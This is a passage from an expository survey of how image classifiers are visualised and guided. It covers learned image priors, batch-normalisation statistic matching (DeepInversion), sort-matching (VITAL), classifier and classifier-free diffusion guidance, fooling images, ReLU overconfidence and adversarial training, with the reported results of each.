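The prior term moves x towards a more typical image of any kind, and the classifier term moves it towards the chosen class. The ratio of ε_2 to ε_1 corresponds to the weight s. Nguyen and colleagues found that separate multipliers worked better than a single one. Older methods are special cases of the formula. Without a prior or noise, it reduces to plain gradient ascent, and with a normal distribution for p(x) and no noise, it reduces to gradient ascent with an L2 penalty.

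The procedure adds noise because the most probable image need not be a good example. If 150,528 pixel values vary independently around an average image, following normal distributions, the most probable image is that average, a featureless blur. Yet nearly all images drawn from the distribution lie about 388 standard deviations away from it. With suitable noise, the procedure draws images at random from p(x|c) instead of seeking the most probable one, though only approximately, because it omits a step that would reject some of the moves.

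The formula needs the gradient of log p(x), which a network can estimate without ever computing p(x). Add a little random noise with variance σ² to photographs, and train a network R, called a denoising autoencoder, to recover the originals. Noise usually turns a photograph into a less probable image, so the correction R(x) − x points back towards more probable ones. For small σ, and with a good enough network,

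∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

(Diffusion models, which came later, rely on the same relation at many noise levels.)

Nguyen and colleagues first applied this directly to pixels, the most literal test of the view that p(x) is missing. The images grew blurrier and changed little over hundreds of steps. The researchers attributed this to a poor model of the data and the difficulty of moving around in pixel space.

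They then searched over codes again, replacing the simple penalty with a learned prior for the code. A separate denoising network for codes made the search move faster than it had in pixel space, but the images were no better than those of the earlier generator method. The version that worked best used the generator itself. The generator turns a code into an image, and AlexNet's features for that image give a new code. The prior's step is the difference between the new code and the old one. If the search reaches an unrealistic code, the generator still tends to produce a realistic image, and that image gives a more ordinary code. In a separate test, the generator tolerated noise in the code of up to 20% of the average activation.

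This method produced much more varied pictures. Its images for "volcano" included dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one peak or two, under skies ranging from blue to black. To check the images' quality, the researchers ran them through another classifier, from Google's Inception family, which recognised the intended class in 59.6% of them, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. A classifier's output is weak evidence of realism when the images were optimised against a classifier, but these were optimised against a different one, AlexNet, so their effect was not limited to that network. The images within a class were still more alike than real photographs of the same class.

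The multipliers in the best version were ε_1 = 0.00001 and ε_2 = 1. They can be compared only loosely with the weights on the line, because the prior's step has its own scale and the generator also constrains the image. Taken literally, they give a classifier weight of 100,000, which on the line would put the optimum at about 5.4, far outside the class. Changing ε_1 had much the same effect as changing s. Without the learned prior, a search for "planetarium" stayed on almost the same image. With a small ε_1 it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large ε_1 it moved through generic images that had little to do with planetariums.

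### Classes and networks the generator did not train on

One objection to these methods is that a generator can only produce what it has learned. If so, a search for an unfamiliar class would fail or return something familiar instead. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports several tests of this objection, all with a generator trained on ImageNet.

One test used a copy of AlexNet trained to classify photographs into the 205 types of place in the MIT Places dataset. The images were about as good as those for ImageNet classes, and they included ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas, none of which the generator had trained on as a class. Its ImageNet training photographs presumably had enough walls, floors and trees in their backgrounds for it to put such scenes together. To check whether the generator was copying photographs, the researchers looked for the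 closest training photographs of the same class, comparing both the pixels and the features in each of AlexNet's eight layers, and found no sign of memorised images.

The images generated for a network that classified video frames into 101 human activities were recognisable but less sharp. This network differed from AlexNet in both design and training data, so the test could not show which difference reduced the sharpness. The generator also produced poor images of human and animal faces, even for parts of an ImageNet network that responded to faces.

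To separate the effects of design and data, Nguyen and colleagues kept the ImageNet classes but replaced AlexNet with the 22-layer GoogLeNet and then a 50-layer ResNet. Image quality fell with GoogLeNet and fell further with the ResNet, whose design is less like AlexNet's. The ResNet was nevertheless more accurate, with the right class among its top five guesses for 93.3% of photographs, against 88.9% for GoogLeNet. The researchers also trained AlexNet on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet, which cut its accuracy on new photographs from 57.4% to 20.2% and 31.5% respectively. Its images became worse but stayed recognisable. Higher accuracy thus seems to improve the images when the design stays the same, but it didn't make up for a change of design.

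This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the view. In Bayes' rule, p(x) is the same whichever classifier it is combined with, and a more accurate classifier should give better pictures with the same prior. One explanation is that this generator learned to draw from AlexNet's own features, so its codes suit AlexNet in particular. Another, which the paper also mentions, is that gradients become less useful as they pass back through a deeper network, in which case the problem is in the search. The paper says that its generators are close to generative models but don't fully qualify, because they define no probability for an image. They limit which images the search can produce, which is a much cruder constraint than assigning each image a probability.

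A learned prior can also be too strong. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) compared ways of reconstructing images from AlexNet's features. It described total variation as weak but relatively unbiased, and found that a learned prior tended to pull results towards the average. An image made with a weak prior shows more of what the classifier responds to, including static, whereas a strong prior may add features only because they are common in photographs.

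*A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) traces the name of the method in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* to the freedom to plug in different priors and conditions. The hardest test in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* replaced the classifier with a captioning network and searched for images to which that network would give a chosen caption. The search produced reasonable pictures for many captions, including different ones for a red car and a blue car. It often failed for people and giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training data.

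Some of the results were fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gradients for ten or fifteen words may conflict, that gradients may weaken as they pass through such a deep combination of networks, and that the captioning network may simply be easy to fool. Even if it was, an accurate p(x) should have made such images too improbable for the search to produce. The generator could still produce unrecognisable images after training on more than a million photographs.

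## Matching real feature statistics and guiding a diffusion model

Later methods came closer to supplying p(x) than the 2016 generators did. Some compare the activations that a generated image produces inside a classifier with those that real photographs produce. Others take ∇log p(x) from a diffusion model, which is trained to estimate it.

### Statistics that the classifier already stores

Each layer of a convolutional network computes many grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel records how strongly one kind of pattern, such as a vertical edge or a patch of fur, appears at each position. Many networks also have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale these numbers, called activations, to keep them in a convenient range. To do this, they store a running mean and variance of each channel's activations over the training photographs.

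*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) turned these stored numbers into a naturalness constraint. The method, called DeepInversion, starts from random noise and optimises a whole batch of images together. Its main penalty is

R_feature(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖

where μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the means and variances of the channels in layer l over the current batch, and m_l and v_l are the values stored during training. The full objective keeps the older penalties as well:

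maximise log p(c|x) − α_tv R_tv(x) − α_2 R_2(x) − α_f R_feature(x)

R_tv is total variation and R_2 is the L2 penalty. Static that raises the classifier's confidence tends to produce activations with unusual averages, and the new penalty discourages this in every layer it covers.

DeepInversion needs no photographs or second network because it gets its information about real images from the activation averages stored in the classifier. The softmax output, p(c|x), does not measure how far an image's activations are from those averages. So p(x) is missing from the classifier's output, but less clearly from everything the network has retained from training.

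Yin and colleagues generated images from a trained classifier (the teacher) so that they could train a new network (the student) to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on those images. They also used the student to test the images, by measuring its accuracy on real photographs from CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Objective used to make the images | VGG-11 teacher, VGG-11 student | VGG-11 teacher, ResNet-18 student | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student |
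|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.6% | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| With total variation and L2 | 36.6% | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| With feature statistics as well | 84.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| With a reward for disagreement as well | 90.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 92.3% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

The reward for disagreement favours images on which the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, which makes the set more varied. Matching the feature statistics produced the largest gain. The ResNet-34 correctly classified all the example images that Yin and colleagues show, whichever objective produced them, so its labels alone could not distinguish the good images from the bad.

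But high student accuracy does not guarantee that people can recognise the images. DAFL, a rival method that trains a generator against the teacher, reached 92.2% accuracy with the ResNet pair, slightly better than DeepInversion without the disagreement reward. Yet Yin and colleagues call DAFL's images "unrecognizable" and compare them to fooling images.

### Matching sorted activations

A channel's mean and variance also omit much of the information in its activations. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 6, 1, 1 and 2 in a real photograph and 4, 0, 5 and 1 in a generated image. Both sets have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 4.25, so a penalty on those two statistics can't distinguish them. But the photograph has one strong response and the generated image has two, which could happen if it showed a fox with an extra pair of ears.

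*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead matches the whole distribution of activations, using a procedure called sort-matching borrowed from work on transferring artistic styles between pictures. It works like this on the two lists above.

1. Sort the photograph's activations: 1, 1, 2, 6.
2. Rank the generated activations. The smallest is 0, followed by 1, 4 and 5.
3. Give each generated activation a target, namely the photograph's value with the same rank. In their original positions, 4, 0, 5 and 1 get the targets 2, 1, 6 and 1.
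4. Average the squared differences: (2² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / 4 = 1.5.

A gradient step then lowers the 4, the weaker of the two strong responses, and raises the 0 and the 5. With several reference photographs, the method sorts each list separately and averages the values of equal rank before step 3.

The targets follow the ranking of the generated image's own responses, so its strongest response stays in the third position even though the photograph's was in the first. The loss therefore doesn't force the image to copy a photograph's layout, but it also doesn't directly constrain how the parts fit together.

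To visualise a class, VITAL uses 50 random training photographs of that class and sums the loss over several layers. Matching only the early layers gives the right colours and textures. Adding later layers gives shape, but also more fine-grained noise. The objective contains no logit or confidence, so only the choice of photographs specifies the class. Unlike the other methods, VITAL therefore does not explicitly search for an image that the classifier assigns to the class.

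VITAL can also visualise a single unit inside the network, using the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. If a unit responds to animal ears but most of its patches also contain grass, matching the patches' activations would add grass to the picture. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by a relevance score before sorting. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the unit's output and divides it among the activations in earlier layers according to how much each contributed. For example, with made-up numbers, an ear activation of 6 with relevance 0.5 becomes 3, while a grass activation of 5 with relevance 0 becomes 0.

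Relevance weighting is optional for classes. With weighting, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, mainly shows the cap and the colour of the spore print, and the stem is largely absent. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how easily people understand the picture and how faithful it is to what the network uses.

They also add small total-variation and L2 penalties to remove leftover noise, and a transparency map that hides regions the optimisation barely changed.

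### How VITAL compares on five networks

Görgün and colleagues tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet: three convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt) and two vision transformers (ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32), which split the image into patches and process them together. The comparison covered DeepInversion, the older Fourier method and its successor, MACO. The last two maximise a logit while representing the image as a sum of waves. DeepInversion needs batch normalisation, so it could not run on ConvNeXt or the transformers.

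The table below gives three measures. Accuracy is how often the visualised network assigns the image to the intended class. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the means and covariances of a network's features for generated and real images, and lower is better. FID normally uses features from Inception v3, but these figures use ResNet50. The last column shows how often CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, picks the right class out of 1,000.

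| Network | Method | Accuracy | FID | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| | MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| | DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| DenseNet121 | Fourier | 15.5% | 410 | 4.9% |
| | MACO | 9.2% | 419 | 9.3% |
| | DeepInversion | 100% | 93 | 10.0% |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 79 | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Fourier | 60.1% | 454 | 2.8% |
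| | MACO | 66.1% | 370 | 7.2% |
| | VITAL | 100.0% | 89 | 63.5% |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier | 25.3% | 448 | 1.7% |
| | MACO | 44.3% | 372 | 3.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.8% | 128 | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 17.0% | 332 | 10.3% |
| | MACO | 24.9% | 281 | 17.5% |
| | VITAL | 89.6% | 174 | 56.0% |

The networks almost always assign VITAL's images to the intended class, even though VITAL does not optimise for a high logit. They mostly misclassify images from the two wave methods, which do maximise the logit. For example, ResNet50 labelled MACO's image of a Maltese dog "silky terrier", with "coral reef" in second place.

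The FID figures favour VITAL and DeepInversion because both methods optimise feature statistics much like those that FID compares. CLIP accuracy is a fairer measure because CLIP was not used to make the images. CLIP recognised between 65% and 71% of real photographs, depending on which network had selected them. Its accuracy on VITAL's images was close to this, and for ViT-L-16 it was higher than on the photographs. VITAL's images are certainly not more realistic than photographs, so CLIP accuracy is probably higher for typical images as well as for realistic ones.

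DeepInversion's result on ResNet50 depends on batch size. When it generated images one at a time instead of in batches of 64, its CLIP accuracy fell from 29.9% to 4.7%, although ResNet50 still classified every image correctly. The stored statistics describe a large collection of photographs, so a single image that matches all of them may have to combine features that never occur together.

VITAL depends on its reference photographs in a similar way. When the researchers put 20 images from other classes into the reference set, CLIP accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50's own accuracy stayed at 99.9% even though the pictures had become worse.

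The researchers also asked 58 volunteers to rate how well images fitted a class name, rate how well images of inner units matched the patches that activate those units, and describe images in their own words without knowing the class. In the two rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 (out of 5) as the other methods. For the free descriptions, a text model measured how close each answer was to the true class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of DeepInversion or MACO. Even its weakest images, at the fifth percentile, scored close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others. The free descriptions are the best evidence here, because people who are given a class name know what to look for.

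In a smaller study, 42 people answered multiple-choice questions about four classes and nine inner units. They answered the class questions correctly 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. The gap is much narrower than in the free descriptions, perhaps because a few colours or textures can be enough to choose between given options.

None of the methods produces photorealistic images, and Görgün and colleagues compare some of VITAL's to paintings by Manet. Complex scenes such as an ambulance remain hard to interpret, a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure, and the ViT-L-32 images for "scorpion" and "water snake" do not clearly show the animal. One would expect these failures from a loss that does little to constrain how the parts of an image are arranged.

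### Adding a classifier's gradient to a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes a photograph x_0 with random noise ε to get x_t = √α_t x_0 + √(1 − α_t) ε, where α_t falls from 1 to 0 as the step number t rises, and a network learns to predict ε from x_t and t. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the procedure removes a little of it and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. After several hundred steps the result looks like a photograph. The predicted noise, multiplied by −1/√(1 − α_t), approximates the score, ∇log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of photographs with noise of level t. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* had tried this relation between denoising and the score directly on pixels, with blurry results, but a diffusion model learns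 it for every noise level.

This provides the missing half of the gradient in Bayes' rule. Dhariwal and Nichol added the other half in 2021, as Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, recount. At each step, the model follows

∇log p_t(x_t) + s ∇log p_t(c|x_t)

The second gradient comes from a classifier, and s has the same role as the weight on the classifier term in the earlier one-dimensional example. The generated images follow a distribution that is only roughly proportional to p(x) p(c|x)^s, because reweighting the noisy images at each step is not the same as reweighting the finished ones.

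Raising s gives images that are easier to classify but less varied. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three classes of points on a plane, each with a Gaussian distribution. As guidance grows stronger, each class shrinks into a smaller region and moves away from the other two. Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding a diffusion model that already received the class label as input, although in theory an unconditional model should be enough because the classifier can provide all the information about the class.

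### Why the classifier can still push the wrong way

The diffusion model gives the search a strong image prior, but an ordinary classifier often guides it poorly, partly because the classifier was trained only on clean photographs and most of the steps involve noisy ones. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on a classifier that labelled celebrity faces as female or not. Its accuracy fell to chance before a quarter of the 400 noise steps had been applied. Without correction, the classifier's gradient pushed the images so far off course that the diffusion model could not recover.

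Training the classifier on noisy images makes it accurate on them, but its gradient, which is all that guidance uses, can still be unreliable. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a network's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. This is possible because the training loss depends on the classifier's outputs at the training images, and a function's values at separate points do not determine its gradients there.

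The diffusion model does not fully prevent adversarial changes either. A faint pattern can raise log p(c|x) much more than it lowers the model's approximate log p(x), and the sum of the two gradients then points towards adding the pattern. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows such a case, in which a ResNet-50 trained on clean images guided an ImageNet diffusion model towards "indigo bird". The classifier's loss fell low even in a run that failed to produce the bird.

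Ho and Salimans raised a related worry about evaluation, writing that one can interpret guided sampling as "attempting to confuse an image classifier with a gradient-based adversarial attack". FID and the Inception Score both depend on an image classifier, so guidance might improve them simply by attacking classifiers of that kind. Barratt and Sharma obtained a near-perfect Inception Score for static, so the worry is reasonable for at least that metric.

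### Repairing the gradient

Dhariwal and Nichol's own remedy was to train the classifier on images with the same noise that the diffusion model uses. Shen and colleagues explain why this improves the classifier's gradient as well as its accuracy. If the absolute value of a loss never exceeds C, then its average over random noise with standard deviation σ has a slope of at most about 0.8 C/σ. Averaging over noise smooths out the steep local changes that adversarial patterns depend on. Shen and colleagues also generated images using only classifiers, taking 1,000 gradient steps from a random background. The noise-trained classifier's images for "cock" and "goldfinch" resembled the birds, while those from an ordinary ResNet-50 were unrecognisable. But the bound grows weaker as σ shrinks, so it offers little protection in the last steps, when the image is nearly clean.

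Kawar and colleagues trained a robust classifier for noisy images. They added a random level of noise to each training photograph, adversarially changed the noisy image by up to a fixed distance until the classifier got it wrong, and trained the classifier to give the right answer anyway. Such training tends to produce gradients in which people can recognise features of the class. They then generated 50,000 128 × 128-pixel ImageNet pictures with each method. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

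| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust noise-trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in FID came from guidance itself, and robustness added only 0.12. Stronger guidance also raises precision and lowers recall. The two classifiers ran at different strengths (s = 1 for the robust one and s = 0.5 for the other, the best value for each), so some of the difference between them may not be due to robustness.

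The researchers therefore also asked people to compare 200 pairs of pictures, each pair generated with the same class and starting noise. In 5,018 judgements about which picture was more realistic and closer to the description, people preferred the robust classifier's picture 40.4% of the time and the ordinary classifier's 32.4%, and saw no difference in the rest. Counted by the majority judgement for each pair, the robust classifier's picture was preferred in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The preference was real but modest, and in some pairs the ordinary classifier gave better lighting and focus.

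A robust classifier also mattered in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026), which uses gradients to correct the intermediate images of a flow model, a relative of diffusion models. The classifier distinguishes generated images from ones that would lead to real photographs. It lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to about 3.5, but its gradients became unstable without adversarial training. A network that estimated the score directly did slightly better, at 3.37.

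Both noise training and adversarial training require a new classifier for each diffusion model. Many people would rather use one that already exists. A common trick is to show the classifier an estimate of the finished image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

where ε_θ is the diffusion model's noise prediction. The classifier then receives something closer to a clean photograph, and its gradient passes back through the diffusion model to x_t. This takes much more memory, and the gradient can still be adversarial.

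Shen and colleagues added two improvements to FreeDoM. They averaged the gradients over random shifts, resizings, colour changes and cut-outs of x̂_0, so that a pattern had to work under all of these changes. They also adapted the step size to the size of the gradient. In a test with text descriptions, they guided an ImageNet diffusion model with CLIP and scored the results with a larger version of CLIP, partly to avoid rewarding adversarial images. Their method scored 27.7, against 25.9 for FreeDoM. With sketches of faces as the guide, FID fell from 52.2 to 41.3. These figures combine both improvements, so they don't show how much came from removing adversarial patterns. The larger CLIP may also share some weaknesses with the smaller one. Shen and colleagues say that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training.

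Vaeth and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over time. Even with x̂_0, the ordinary classifier's gradient changed direction more between neighbouring steps than that of a noise-trained classifier. They replaced it with a running average,

v_new = 0.99 v_old + 0.01 g

where g is the latest gradient. Directions that persist over many steps build up, and those that keep changing mostly cancel. The average starts at zero, which also keeps the guidance weak in the earliest steps, when the image is almost pure noise and the gradient is least reliable.

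They measured success with a class FID, which compares the generated images only with real images of the target class. On the small celebrity faces, the stabilised ordinary classifier reached 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier. On artificial pictures of sports balls, guidance towards "baseball" raised the share that the classifier labelled as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1% and cut the class FID from 155.2 to 18.5. On larger faces, more than 99% of the images received the target label and the class FID fell by 7.5. The accuracy figures come from the same classifier that guided the images, so adversarial patterns could have produced them. The class FID is better evidence, but these tasks had only two or three classes, so the results do not show how well the method would perform on ImageNet.

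### Guidance without a separate classifier

Ho and Salimans avoided the problem by removing the classifier. They trained a single diffusion network that usually received the class label along with the noisy image. At random, the training procedure replaced the label with a blank, so the network also learned to predict noise without knowing the class. This gives estimates of both ∇log p(x|c) and ∇log p(x), and Bayes' rule turns them into the gradient that a classifier would have supplied:

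∇log p(c|x) = ∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)

Substituting this into the guidance formula gives

∇log p(x) + s [∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)]

Ho and Salimans write s as 1 + w. With s = 1, this is the class-conditional model. Larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes the class from images in general, so they also reduce variety. If both estimates were exact, the result would be identical to guidance by a perfect classifier, and would also tend to overshoot the centre of the class.

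Real networks' two estimates are inexact, and the difference between them is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans conclude that a step in this direction cannot be a gradient-based attack on a classifier. Their method still reached a trade-off between FID and Inception Score similar to that of classifier guidance, so such gains do not require an attack on a classifier. This result does not show how much of classifier guidance's own gains came from such an attack.

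*Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the method's images as significantly better than those from classifier guidance. It says this is because a model of p(x|c) has to account for the whole image, whereas a classifier may ignore most of it, as AlexNet did when it needed only a grid of buttons to label an image "remote control".

Classifier guidance still has the practical advantage, noted by Kawar and colleagues, that one can add new classes, or ask for several in the same picture, without retraining the diffusion model. Classifier-free guidance cannot show what a particular classifier responds to, because it uses no classifier. Görgün and colleagues see diffusion models as a promising route to photorealistic feature visualisation, but warn that artefacts from the diffusion model could make the pictures less faithful to the network under study.

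## The view that the classifier must be changed

A generator or a diffusion model can keep a search away from static, but it does not change the classifier, which would still label the same static a lion with near certainty. Some researchers regard this as the real problem. In their view, the search works correctly because it finds an image in the class region, the set of all images that the classifier assigns to the class with high confidence. If the search finds static, the region contains static, and the remedy is to train or design the classifier differently.

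On this view, a classifier should assign lower confidence to static, and maximising its confidence in "lion" should produce a picture of a lion. The second requirement is harder to meet.

### Retraining on fooling images

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, training a network to recognise fooling images. They evolved patterned images that fooled one network, added them to the dataset as an extra class, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. Then they evolved images to fool the new network.

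For handwritten digits, the first round added 6,000 fooling images to the training set, about as many as there are examples of each digit, and each later round added 1,000 more. The networks learned to reject the old fooling images, but evolution kept finding new ones. By the fifteenth network, a quarter of the training images were fooling images, yet evolution still found unrecognisable images that this network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

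Retraining seemed to work better on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images, seven times the number of photographs in a typical class, and the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder in the fooling class. These came from the same kind of pattern-drawing network as the fooling images, so the retrained network had partly learned to spot the generator's style, which is easier to tell apart from photographs than from pen strokes. Gradient ascent on the pixels produces images in a quite different style, so the fall to 11.7% is weak evidence that the retrained network would resist images made that way.

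### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that one common kind of network always remains highly confident on some inputs. These networks are built from ReLUs, components that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

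By the theorem, if we multiply almost any input x by a growing number α, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1. The argument has four steps.

1. The inputs αx lie on a straight line leading away from zero. The flat-sided regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually stays in a single region.
2. In that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where the weights v_k and the constant a_k are fixed.
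3. One class almost always has the largest v_k · x, so its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

For example, if the leading class's logit grows by 0.1 more than each of the nine others whenever α rises by 1, it is ahead by about 10 at α = 100. The classifier's confidence in that class is then 99.96%.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have exactly the same weights in any region, and such a match would be very unlikely in a trained network. It does not cover networks with other components, such as vision transformers. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance from the input to each training example, spreads its probability almost evenly far from the data. High confidence far from the data is therefore a consequence of the design of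 the networks that the theorem covers.

Whether high confidence far from the training data is a defect depends on what p(c|x) is supposed to mean. In Barratt and Sharma's example, where two classes follow bell curves on a line, even the exactly correct confidence tends to 1 far from both classes. Hein and colleagues want confidence to fall wherever there were no training data, which means p(c|x) must carry some information about p(x).

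Pixel values have upper and lower limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1. After clipping, the network still had more than 95% confidence in 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping turns nearly nine-tenths of the values into 1, so the images are almost white with dark specks.

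Their remedy adds as many noise images as photographs to the training data and penalises the network for high confidence in any class when it classifies noise. The simpler version, CEDA, applies the penalty to the noise images themselves. At each training step, the stronger version, ACET, first searches for the most confidently classified image that differs from the noise by at most 0.3 in any value, then lowers the network's confidence on that image. The table gives the average confidence in the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where equal confidence in every class would be 0.10.

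| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Photographs from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

CEDA failed once the noise was optimised, much as retraining on fooling images had failed on digits. ACET kept confidence low even when the search ran for five times as many steps as in training, and its error rate on photographs was no higher. But the search in this test could change each value by at most 0.3, and someone making a fooling image has no such limit. The optimised noise also looked nothing like a photograph for any of the three networks, so ACET removed confidence in noise without making the search produce a recognisable picture.

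### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which Kawar and colleagues used for guidance, works close to the photographs instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the photographs, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within a small distance of each one:

min over weights of: average over (x, y) of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of: −log p(y|x + δ)

Here y is the correct label and δ is a change to the pixels. The procedure estimates the inner maximum by taking a few gradient steps on the pixels before each update of the weights. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven steps and ε = 3 for ImageNet, measuring the size of δ as the square root of the summed squared changes. A change of size 3 spread evenly over 150,528 values alters each by about 0.008, or two brightness levels out of 255.

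In the toy "lion" classifier described earlier, changing every value by 0.1 can move the logit by 15 because the effects of many small weights add up. If adversarial training allowed changes of that size, the loss on every lion photograph would be calculated from a logit 15 lower than the photograph's actual logit. Training has to shrink the weights to reduce this penalty, and it keeps large ones only where they help classify the photographs enough to outweigh it.

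### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ordinary training may keep the many small weights because they make the classifier more accurate. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but are too faint for people to notice, and that classifiers use these patterns because training rewards only accuracy.

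In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it stays so under the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps classify new photographs, but a small change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong class.

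To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that appear to have the wrong labels.

1. Take a training photograph from CIFAR-10, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Add the altered photograph to a new training set with the label "cat".
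4. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

When the target classes were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Gabriel Goh found that traces of visible features could account for a little of this accuracy. A stricter version avoids that problem by giving all images of a class the same wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that relies on visible dog features will misclassify real dogs. A network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, so the faint changes must have carried information that also holds for real photographs.

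The result challenges naturalness constraints. Ilyas and colleagues argue that penalties and priors make pictures of a network's features more pleasant to look at by hiding patterns that the network uses. They conclude that such pictures can be both understandable and faithful only if the network is trained differently.

Other researchers have questioned how much the account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* itself mentions that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real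 Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are real features, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

The account also explains altered photographs better than it explains fooling images. The relabelling experiment used only altered photographs, and a faint pattern that predicts "cat" in photographs may not be evidence of anything in static. Even if a classifier had learned only predictive features, its high confidence on static could be unjustified.

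### Why a robust classifier's gradient looks different

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which one can calculate how adversarial training changes the gradient. Two classes follow normal distributions with opposite centres and the same spread. Suppose that images vary only in the shape of the object and in a faint stripe pattern.

| | Class centres | Variance | Weight in the best classifier |
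|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | −1 and +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes | −0.1 and +0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |

The best weight for each feature is its centre divided by its variance. The stripes differ only slightly between the classes, but very reliably, so the best classifier depends mostly on them. Gradient ascent on this classifier changes the stripes a hundred times as fast as the shape, and a person sees almost no change in the object.

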